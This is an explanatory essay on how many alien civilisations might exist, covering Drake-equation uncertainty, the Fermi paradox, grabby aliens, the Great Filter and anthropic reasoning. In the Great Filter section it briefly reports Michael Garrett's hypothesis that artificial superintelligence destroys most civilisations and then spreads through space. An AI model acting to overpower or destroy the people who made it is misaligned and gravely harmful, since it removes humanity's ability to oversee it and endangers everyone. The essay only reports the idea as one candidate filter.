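Searches so far leave most possibilities open, so estimates of the number of civilisations still rely on best guesses for the factors in the Drake equation. Multiplying those guesses can give a very misleading answer even if each one is reasonable.

### An average of 100 and an empty galaxy

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, illustrate the problem with an invented example. Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises at a star is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that gives 100 civilisations on average. If that were the true chance, the probability of an empty galaxy would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 in 10⁴⁴.

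But we don't know that each factor is really 0.1. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from between 0 and 0.2, many times over, 21% of the simulated galaxies were empty. The average was still 100, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulled it up, and the median expected number was only about 9. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If all nine factors are 0.05 instead of 0.1, the expected number falls from 100 to 0.2.

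### How likely we are to be alone

Sandberg and colleagues then applied this method to the Drake equation. They first drew values for each factor at random from other researchers' published guesses. The average for N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, was 53 million. Even so, N had a 30% chance of being below 1, which they count as our being alone in the galaxy, and a 10% chance of being below 10⁻¹⁰, which would probably make us alone in the observable universe.

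Published guesses tend to be overconfident, so the team also chose ranges of its own:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R∗ | 1 to 100 stars a year |
| f_p and n_p | 0.1 to 1 each |
| f_l | Almost 0 to almost 1 (see below) |
| f_i | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years |

Every power of ten within a factor's range has equal weight, except for f_l. For that factor, the team started with the average number of times life would begin on a habitable planet. They gave this average a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, so values as small as 10⁻⁴⁰ are quite likely.

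They defend this spread by pointing out that life may have needed a long molecule to assemble by chance. A particular sequence of 50 RNA letters is one of about 10³⁰ possibilities, while a sequence of 100 letters is one of about 10⁶⁰. Not knowing whether life needed 50 letters or 100 therefore makes the odds uncertain by a factor of 10³⁰.

With these ranges, the average for N is 27 million but the median is 0.32. The chance that we are alone is 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Sandberg and colleagues then calculated how different kinds of failed search would change these figures:

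| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of the starlight in any of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Finding no civilisations at nearby stars is very weak evidence that intelligent life is rare, even if the searches would have detected any that were there. The absence of settlers from other stars is much stronger evidence, but only if civilisations usually spread once they can.

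### Objections to the priors

The result for the observable universe depends entirely on f_l. If life began on every habitable planet, the team's lowest values for the other factors would still give an N of 10⁻⁵, so N can fall below 10⁻¹⁰ only if life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in 100,000. Anyone confident that life begins on at least 1% of them should reject the 38% figure altogether.

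The argument from long molecules is also open to question. It resembles a calculation by the biologist Cyrus Levinthal, in which a protein that tried out shapes at random would take far longer than the age of the universe to fold. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has given them sequences that guide the process. Sandberg and colleagues reply that nothing had evolved before life began, so a similar shortcut would need some other explanation. Their reply is fair, but chemists may still find one, and the argument does not show that a spread of 50 powers of ten is better than a spread of 10.

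Greater uncertainty about a fraction mostly adds very low values, because a fraction can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0. Discovering that life might use some unfamiliar chemistry would add a way for life to begin, but it could also make f_l more uncertain and so make an empty universe look more likely. One very small factor is enough to leave the galaxy without other civilisations, so to be confident that they exist, we would need good evidence that none of the factors is tiny. We don't have that evidence for f_l or f_i.

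Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, reach a similar conclusion without estimating the separate factors. They imagine a fixed number of places where a civilisation could live. Civilisations appear in empty places at one rate and die out at another. When these balance, the fraction of places with a civilisation is

F = r / (1 + r)

where r is the birth rate divided by the death rate. If r is 1,000, civilisations occupy 99.9% of the places, and if r is 0.001, they occupy about 0.1%. If every power of ten for r is equally likely, the galaxy is probably either almost full or almost empty. It does not seem to be full, so anyone who expects a search to succeed has to assume that r happens to lie in the narrow range between.

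A survey of 10,000 stars might succeed if F were only about 1 in 10,000, so it might succeed with r anywhere from about 10⁻⁴ to 1. That range would contain 20% of the probability below 1 if r could be as low as 10⁻²⁰, but 4% if r could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016), Brian Lacki uses an even wider prior, which gives probabilities between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ the same weight as those between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. He calculates an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe, or between 1.4% and 47% under other assumptions.

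### How improbable technology would have to be

*A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species* (Frank and Sullivan, 2015) uses counts of stars and planets to calculate how unlikely technology would have to be for humans to be the only technological species ever to exist.

They started with 2 × 10²² stars in the observable universe and 0.2 planets in the habitable zone per star, which gives 4 × 10²¹ planets. For humans to be alone, the expected number of technological species has to be low, and they chose 0.01. The chance that a given planet ever produces one is then

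0.01 / (4 × 10²¹) = 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴

If the true chance is above about 2.5 × 10⁻²², we would expect at least one other technological species at some time in the history of the observable universe. For the Milky Way alone, the chance would have to be above about 1 in 60 billion.

Frank and Sullivan's calculation contains no evidence about biology, so it cannot show that the chance of intelligent life arising on a planet is above 10⁻²⁴. Frank and Sullivan leave the true value unknown. It could be lower if intelligent life depends on many unlikely steps. For example, a planet that needed 40 independent pieces of luck, each with a one in four chance, would have a chance of 8 × 10⁻²⁵ of getting them all. Frank and Sullivan also count species that died out billions of years ago in galaxies we will never reach, so even if the chance is far above 10⁻²⁴, there could be no other intelligent life in our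 galaxy now.

In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Max Baak and Hella Snoek treat our existence as evidence against very low values of n, the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe. The chance that there is at least one civilisation is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, which is under 5% when n is below 0.051, so they rule out those values. They then reran the analysis by Sandberg and colleagues, and adding this limit reduced the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%.

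Their starting figure of 26% is lower than the original 38%, probably because they measured the spread of 50 for f_l in natural logarithms, which makes it only about 22 powers of ten. A rough calculation with that narrower spread gives 27%.

The limit relies on Whitmire's disputed argument that life on Earth is a fair sample, and on the assumption that nothing lies beyond the observable universe. The observable universe ends where it does only because light from farther away has not had time to reach us, and cosmologists think that the whole universe is much larger and may be infinite. In a large enough universe, civilisations would arise somewhere even if the chance per planet were 10⁻⁴⁰. The members of each one would find only their own civilisation in the region they could see, as we do.

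| Estimate | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues, published guesses | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues, their own ranges | 38% |
| Baak and Snoek, with the lower limit | 2.4% |
| Lacki | 82% (53% to 98.6%) |

No new observation separates these estimates. They differ because the researchers chose different priors and disagree about whether our existence is evidence.

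### If microbes turn out to be common

An example with invented ranges shows how much a real discovery could change the estimate. Suppose that one habitable planet forms in the galaxy each year. Suppose also that f_l and f_i each lie between 10⁻²⁰ and 1, with equal weight for every power of ten, and that f_c and L have the ranges from Sandberg and colleagues. Then suppose astronomers find microbes with separate origins on so many planets that f_l must be between 0.1 and 1.

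| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in f_l (powers of ten) | 20 | 1 |
| Uncertainty in f_i | 20 | 20 |
| Uncertainty in f_c | 2 | 2 |
| Uncertainty in L | 8 | 8 |
| Median N | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance that N is below 1 | 96% | 77% |
| Chance that N is below 10⁻¹⁰ | 71% | 28% |

The discovery raises the median estimate of N by a factor of about 3 billion and makes it likely that another civilization exists somewhere in the observable universe. We are still probably alone in the galaxy, because the discovery does not narrow the range for f_i, f_c or L.

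Most of the remaining disagreement would be about f_i. If f_i had to be between 0.001 and 1, as Sandberg and colleagues assumed, the chance that N is below 1 would fall to 14% instead of 77%. But they could choose such a narrow range only because their f_l excludes planets whose life can't evolve complexity. They suggest that some microbes might have genetic systems too inflexible for that, so finding such microbes everywhere would not show that their f_l is high.

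### The Fermi paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, and the puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox. Fermi did not argue that aliens don't exist. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he supposed that travel between stars was not feasible or that travellers had never found Earth.

The astronomer Michael Hart made the stronger argument in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He began with the fact that no beings from space live here now and considered four kinds of explanation: they cannot travel so far, they don't want to, they have not had time, or they came but did not stay. He argued that all four fail and concluded that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy.

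His case depends on how quickly a species could spread. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years. If stops at each star made the journey take ten times as long, settlers would still finish in about 1% of the galaxy's age. Sandberg and colleagues collected estimates ranging from less than a million years to 10 billion, with most around 10 million. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could spread without sending people, by building one probe that made copies of itself from material at each star and sent them on to others.

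The argument is difficult to answer by describing what aliens might prefer, because nearly all of them would have to share the preference. If the galaxy has had a million civilisations and 99% of them destroyed themselves or stayed at home, 10,000 would have been left to settle it. But this reply works only if there have been many civilisations, because if there have been three, all of them could easily have stayed at home.

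Sandberg and colleagues therefore think there is no paradox. The silence is surprising only to someone who was already confident that the galaxy had many civilisations, and the Drake factors are too uncertain to justify that confidence. A critic can reject their value for f_l and still accept this point, because even moderate uncertainty leaves a reasonable chance that there are no other civilisations in the galaxy.

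The silence may also be less complete than Hart assumed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machines could spread between stars without making changes we would notice. No search so far has ruled this out.

### Expanding civilisations and our early date

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to calculate where any expanding civilisations are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls and prevents new civilisations from arising there.

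Hanson and colleagues first ask why we appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so planets around these longer-lived stars should produce most civilisations. By their calculation, over 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

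Grabby civilisations would explain why we are so early. If they will soon fill the universe, no other civilisation can evolve independently after that, so we should compare our arrival date only with those of civilisations that evolve before then.

The model has only three inputs:

| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a grabby civilisation rises with time (the power n) | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 | The timing of events in Earth's history |
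| How often grabby civilisations arise | Often enough to make today a typical starting date | Humanity's date |
| How fast they spread | More than half the speed of light | We don't see any |

The speed follows from a selection effect. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that starts a billion light years away and spreads at 10% of the speed of light would be visible to us for 9 billion years before it arrived. At 75%, it would be visible for only about 330 million years. We are therefore unlikely to see a fast civilisation before it reaches us. In most places from which we could see one, it would already have arrived and we would not have evolved.

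Hanson and colleagues calculate from these inputs that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. They estimate that roughly one arises per million galaxies, and that our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

The model gives little hope of finding a quieter civilisation nearby. We should expect one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 arise for each grabby one. If quiet civilisations last a million years, the ratio must be above 10 million for us to expect one in the galaxy now. But a higher ratio also means a lower chance that our own descendants will ever expand.

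This argument depends on humanity having appeared surprisingly early, which it may not have. If the hard-steps model is wrong, as Mills and colleagues suspect, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage in producing intelligent life. If planets around small stars are rarely habitable, the Sun is not unusually short-lived among stars with habitable planets. Hanson and colleagues reply that problems such as flares and lost atmospheres rule out planets around small stars only if life has to follow a path like Earth's. Ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of these problems.

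The conclusion also depends on the rule used to reason about observers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* tested several rules, using priors similar to those Sandberg and colleagues drew from the literature. The self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, makes it almost certain that many grabby civilisations will appear in the part of the universe we could reach or signal. The self-sampling assumption, which treats us as a random member of all advanced civilisations, gives about an 85% chance that none will.

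Hanson and colleagues also implicitly used the self-sampling assumption, but reached the opposite conclusion. They differ mainly because the report allows for the possibility that planets of small stars, such as red dwarfs, are uninhabitable, which would explain our early date without any aliens. If those planets can definitely support advanced life, the self-sampling assumption also favours grabby civilisations. Telescopes could therefore test part of the argument by checking whether planets of red dwarfs usually keep their atmospheres.

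In the online discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, its author also said that Hanson and colleagues make an error in anthropic reasoning by combining two inferences. They estimate the number of hard steps partly from how little habitable time Earth has left, then reason from how typical our date is among all civilisations. The author accepted, however, that there are other reasons to expect many hard steps.

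The argument also depends on expansion being visible. If grabby civilisations change their surroundings only subtly, our failure to see them is not evidence that they spread fast. Hanson and colleagues accept this and suggest looking for the borders of these civilisations' territories, which would appear as large, faint arcs across the sky.

### What scientists expect

Between February and June 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues surveyed researchers on whether they agreed that life of various kinds is likely to exist elsewhere in the universe (*Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life*, 2025).

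| Likely to exist elsewhere | Group | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Life of at least a basic kind | Astrobiologists | 86.6% |
| Life of at least a basic kind | Other scientists | 88.4% |
| Organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria | Astrobiologists | 67.4% |
| Organisms with cognitive abilities like ours or better | Astrobiologists | 58.2% |

Between 37% and 45% of the people contacted replied. Under 2% of astrobiologists disagreed that basic life exists beyond Earth, and 10.2% disagreed that intelligent life does. The rest of those who did not agree were neutral. Astrobiologists were no more likely than other scientists to agree that basic life exists, so the result does not seem to come from optimists choosing the field. Physicists and biologists gave similar answers.

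These percentages are the shares of respondents who agreed, not probabilities that life exists. If every respondent thought the chance of intelligent life elsewhere was 60%, 100% of them could agree that it is likely. The question also covers the whole universe. Someone who believes the universe is infinite could agree that intelligent life exists elsewhere and still think we are alone in the part we can see.

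Agreement among scientists is most valuable when they have examined evidence that could have shown them to be wrong. Here they share the same single example of life and the same uncertainty about f_l and f_i, so 500 opinions are not 500 independent pieces of evidence. Vickers and colleagues recognise part of this problem, arguing that a consensus without much evidence justifies moderate but not high confidence. When a reviewer objected that the evidence is effectively zero, they cited an informal panel of four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology, who counted indirect evidence and scored the evidence at 7 out of 10. The size of the universe and the abundance of planets are indirect evidence for life somewhere, but they do not show how often life begins.

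Scientists are much more cautious when they have measurements to judge. After the 2025 announcements about K2-18 b and the spotted rock on Mars, a survey of hundreds of astrobiologists found that most did not think scientists had probably found life, according to IBTimes UK's *Did NASA Find Alien Life?*.

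## What discovering simple life would change

Finding microbes that arose independently on another planet would be the best evidence yet that life starts easily. According to one well-known argument, it would also be a bad sign for humanity's future.

### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that none of the roughly 10²² stars in the observable universe seems to have produced a civilisation that spreads through space and visibly changes what it reaches. He argued that something must make that outcome extremely improbable, and called it the Great Filter.

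Hanson listed the steps that lead to expansion through space: a suitable planetary system, a self-copying molecule, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular bodies, tool-using animals with large brains, our present stage, and finally the expansion itself. At least one of these steps must be much harder than it looks. If the hard step was the first cell, our ancestors have already been lucky, but if it is the last step, we will probably fail too. Hanson described evidence of extraterrestrials as "likely bad (though valuable) news" because the easier it was to get this far, the harder the remaining steps must be.

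In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) applied the argument to Mars and hoped that probes would find the planet sterile: "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit." Microbes that arose there independently would suggest that life has begun millions of times in the galaxy, which would leave fewer steps in our past that could be the filter. Fossils of more complex life would be worse news because they would leave even fewer.

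### One filter in three possible places

Suppose there is exactly one filter, equally likely to be early (at the origin of life), in the middle (between microbes and technology) or late (after technology). Suppose also that the probability of independent microbes on a neighbouring planet is 0.001 if the filter is early, and 0.5 if it is in the middle or late, because life then starts easily.

Finding such microbes would almost rule out an early filter. The probabilities of a middle filter and a late filter would each rise from one third to about one half. Their relative odds would stay the same, because the microbes were equally likely under both. The discovery would therefore not be evidence that civilisations tend to destroy themselves rather than that microbes rarely evolve into species that can build technology.

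Other finds would have different effects. In the table, each find is 500 times less probable if the filter comes before the stage the life had reached, the same ratio as for the microbes. A middle filter is equally likely to come before or after the evolution of animals. The last column is based on the assumption that humanity has an even chance of spreading through space if the filter is behind us, and almost none if it is ahead.

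| Independent find on a neighbouring planet | Early filter | Middle filter | Late filter | Chance that humanity spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Microbes | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Fossils of complex animals | 0.1% | 33% | 67% | 17% |
| Ruins of a dead technological civilisation | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

Only finding the ruins of a technological civilization would make a late filter nearly certain. If we found only animals, we could still hope that the hard step was the one from animals to technology, which we have already taken.

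A lifeless Mars would be mildly good news, lowering the probability of a late filter from 33% to 25%. *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) makes the same point about the solar system as a whole. But the size of the drop depends on how likely life was to appear on Mars if life starts easily. If that chance was 0.05 instead of 0.5, a lifeless Mars would lower the probability of a late filter only to 32.8%.

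Radio signals are harder to interpret. Hanson thought they would be bad news, especially if they came from nearby, because they would show that many civilisations reach our stage and then fail to spread. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, argue that abundant technosignatures would be encouraging. Both can be right, depending on how long the other civilisations' technology has lasted. Technology that had lasted for a million years would show that some civilisations survive the dangers that come after our stage, but a century-old transmitter would be no evidence either way.

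Wilman and colleagues also suggest that finding biosignatures but no technosignatures would be evidence for a late filter. That seems too strong, because a middle filter would produce the same pattern, and we could hardly detect a civilisation like ours.

### What could stop nearly everyone

A late filter would have to stop almost every civilisation. Bostrom considers asteroids and supervolcanoes poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. A collapse that a society recovers from in a few thousand years would not be enough either, since many planets are billions of years older than Earth and their civilisations would have had time to collapse and recover a thousand times. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is some technology that nearly all advanced civilisations discover and that nearly always destroys them.

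Wilman and colleagues discuss Michael Garrett's proposal that artificial superintelligence ends most civilisations within 100 to 200 years of their becoming technological. But machines capable of destroying their makers might then spread through space themselves, in which case we should still expect to see signs of them.

Even if we were certain that the filter is late, it would not follow that humanity will go extinct. Hanson mentions that travel between stars may be effectively impossible, which would leave us with a good chance of surviving but little chance of leaving the solar system. Wilman and colleagues suggest that long-lived civilisations may be the ones that stop growing. If humanity's energy use kept rising by 2.6% a year, the resulting heat would begin to warm the planet directly by about 2250. Peaceful societies that stayed at home would fit the silence as well as extinct ones.

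### Several filters

The three-way calculation assumes a single filter, but Hanson's best guess was that there are many. He supposed nine hard biological steps, along with finding a suitable planet and not destroying ourselves. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of all 11 is 10⁻²², low enough to explain why we see nobody among 10²² stars.

On this account, our chance of getting through the last step is already only 1%. If microbes on Mars showed that one of the 11 steps was easy, the other ten would have to be harder for the overall probability to stay the same. If the added difficulty were spread equally, the chance of passing each of the ten would fall to about 1 in 160. But the remaining biological steps could also account for all of the added difficulty, in which case our chance would stay at 1%.

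Sandberg and colleagues think the early steps could easily be hard enough to explain the silence, so they conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival. Finding microbes that arose independently of life on Earth would weaken this argument but not defeat it, because the steps from microbes to technology could still be hard enough.

### Priors that make it good news

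Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested Bostrom's argument without assuming that the filter is in one place. Their model has three unknown probabilities:

- r, that a suitable planet produces simple life
- s, that simple life then leads to a civilisation like ours
- q, that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe

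If there are N suitable planets, the chance of seeing no such supercivilisation is (1 − rsq)^N. Finding simple life on one planet multiplies the weight of each combination by r, and finding a civilisation like ours multiplies it by rs. With 10²² planets, the model gives roughly these average values of q:

| Prior | Silence alone | With simple life on one planet | With a civilisation like ours on one planet |
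|---|---|---|---|
| r, s and q independent, all values equally likely | 4% | 2% | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| r, s and q independent, every power of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ equally likely | 0.42% | 0.35% | 7 × 10⁻²² |
| r, s and q always equal, every power of ten equally likely | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first two priors support Bostrom, although under the second, finding simple life hardly matters. The third reverses the result because it assumes that a universe is either good or bad at producing complexity in general, so success at one stage is a reason to expect success at the others.

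Verendel and Häggström consider the third prior too extreme, but they show that a small departure from it gives the same reversal. The reversal isn't very comforting, however, because if all three probabilities are equal, they must be tiny to explain the silence, and a hundredfold improvement still leaves humanity with about a 1 in 40 million chance.

### Life with a shared ancestor

The argument also depends on the life having begun independently of life on Earth. If the filter's position doesn't affect how likely microbes were to have travelled between Earth and Mars, proof that Martian microbes were related to life on Earth would leave the three probabilities at one third each.

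If nobody could tell where the microbes came from, the result would be in between. With a 10% chance of transfer, an early filter would still have a probability of about 8%, and the probability of a late one would rise to 46% instead of 50%. We might end up in this position with the ancient rock at Bright Angel.

### Two rules for reasoning about our own existence

All these calculations leave out the fact that we exist. Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence, and their two main rules give different answers.

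The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random member of a reference class, a group of observers who actually exist. The self-indication assumption treats you as a random member of all possible observers, so a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it predicts who could be you.

Xu's *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* illustrates the self-indication assumption with an example from the philosophical literature. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or 1,000 if tails, each in a numbered room. You are one of them.

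| What you know | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Only that you exist | Even odds | 100 to 1 for tails |
| Your room is among the first ten | 100 to 1 for heads | Even odds |

The same disagreement affects the Great Filter. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, found that the self-indication assumption favours a late filter. Hanson's blog post *Very Bad News* explains the argument with three imaginary worlds of three planets each. In one world the filter comes before life, and in another it comes before intelligence. One planet reaches our stage in each of these. In the third world the filter comes before space colonisation, so all three planets reach our stage. This late-filter world therefore has three of the five planets where we could be, so its probability rises from one third to 60%.

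Real filters would have to block far more than two planets in three. If an early or middle filter let one planet reach our stage while a late filter let a billion do so, the odds in favour of a late filter would be about a billion to one. Finding microbes on Mars would then barely change the probability of a late filter, which would already be almost certain. Hanson accepted the argument and became more supportive of building refuges where some people could survive a disaster.

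The self-sampling assumption gives less definite results because they depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose it. If the class contains only people in civilisations at our stage, our existence favours none of the three filters, and the table of discoveries does not change. Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* points out that this changes if the class also includes our descendants. We would be surprisingly early members of that class if humanity went on to fill the galaxy, so our early position favours a future with fewer people. This is essentially the "doomsday argument".

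### How far to trust the gloomier rule

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, worked out the effect of the self-indication assumption in a model of civilisations that expand between galaxies. If q is the chance that a civilisation like ours eventually expands, the assumption divides the prior weight of each value of q by q. Someone who was evenly split between q = 50% and q = 0.5% should become 99% confident in 0.5%. The same correction applies separately to every independent danger that all civilisations face. It would still hold after a search that found no expanding civilisations, though our own successful expansion would undo it, too late to be useful.

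Their model also makes a prediction that we could test sooner. The rule favours slow spacecraft, because slow expansion leaves more empty space in which civilisations like ours can arise. Someone who thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light were equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the lower one. Olson and Ord say that if very fast spacecraft start to look practical, that would also count against the gloomy conclusion about survival. But a complete survey of the sky that found no expanding civilisations would remove the prediction about speed and leave the one about survival, so the test works only to the extent that we don't yet know what is out there. They leave open how much of that survey astronomers have already done.

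Another objection, made in *SIA won't doom you*, is that the strength of any filter depends on how long civilisations have had to appear, and we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If civilisations became possible only recently, many could be at our stage now without any having had time to reach us. A more detailed model does give a milder result. In Center on Long-Term Risk's simulations, in the world that best fitted our situation under either rule, about 2.5% of civilisations like ours go on to expand, which is a low chance but much higher than one in a billion.

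Xu, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, replies by accepting the self-indication assumption for the sake of argument and working out what else it implies. A civilisation that filled many galaxies could run computer simulations containing far more people in our apparent situation than could ever exist on natural planets. The assumption should therefore favour worlds where some civilisations do expand, and where we are probably simulated. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* uses similar reasoning to argue that life probably spreads between stars, because that would produce many more civilisations.

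It is hard to trust a rule that can establish so much about physics and biology without any observations. But the self-sampling assumption also has odd results, and nobody has found a rule that has none. It seems reasonable to take a late filter somewhat more seriously because of Grace's argument, but not to treat it as nearly certain.

### Whether others would take our place

Some philosophers think most of what matters morally lies in the distant future, because far more people could live then than are alive now. On this view, the worst thing about human extinction would be losing all those future lives. These philosophers usually assume that if humanity disappeared, the space we would have settled would stay empty.

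It might not. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* considers the possibility that others would settle it. The value of our settling a region, compared with our never reaching it, is then

h − f × a

where h is the value of human settlement, a is the value of settlement by others, and f is the fraction of the space that others would settle in our absence. Maxime Riché, in *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, puts f at 84% or more. The table uses that figure and sets h at 1.

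| Settlement by others would be | a | Value of humanity settling |
|---|---|---|
| Better than ours | 1.5 | −0.26 |
| As good as ours | 1 | 0.16 |
| Half as good | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Worth nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | −0.5 | 1.42 |

So even if others would settle nearly everything, the value of humanity's survival could shrink by 84%, stay the same or grow. If the settlers were unconscious machines, for example, many people would say their civilisation had no value in itself. If they were sentient but kept billions of other sentient beings in misery, human survival would be worth more than in an empty universe. It would be worth less if humans were the ones likely to cause such misery.

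There is little evidence about any of this. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that powerful future agents will probably care about some things we value or are neutral towards, and will rarely value exactly what we think is bad. If that is also true of aliens, a is more likely to be positive than negative. But a civilisation could cause a great deal of suffering through indifference.

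The 84% is also uncertain because, as Riché explains elsewhere, it relies on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice. This theory counts your choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, such theories can have the same practical effect as the self-indication assumption, which implies that expanding civilisations are common. The self-sampling assumption instead gives an 85% chance that no expanding civilisations are within our reach. The average value of f is then only about 13% (0.15 × 84%), and human settlement keeps 87% of its value even if others would do equally well.

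*Parfit Singer Aliens* goes further and claims that discovering alien life nearby would make humanity's future a vanishingly small part of what matters, because another civilisation would take our place if we died out. But microbes could lead to such a replacement only if they evolved into a species that built spacecraft, spread, and lived in a way that was worth about as much as what we would have done. Even then, the replacement would not make up for the deaths of the 8 billion people alive now.

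Finding microbes that arose independently on Mars would therefore affect f in two opposite ways. It would mean that more planets have life, which gives another species more chances to reach the stars, but it would also make a late filter more probable. If there is a late filter, hardly any species spread, and the space that humanity leaves empty will probably stay empty.
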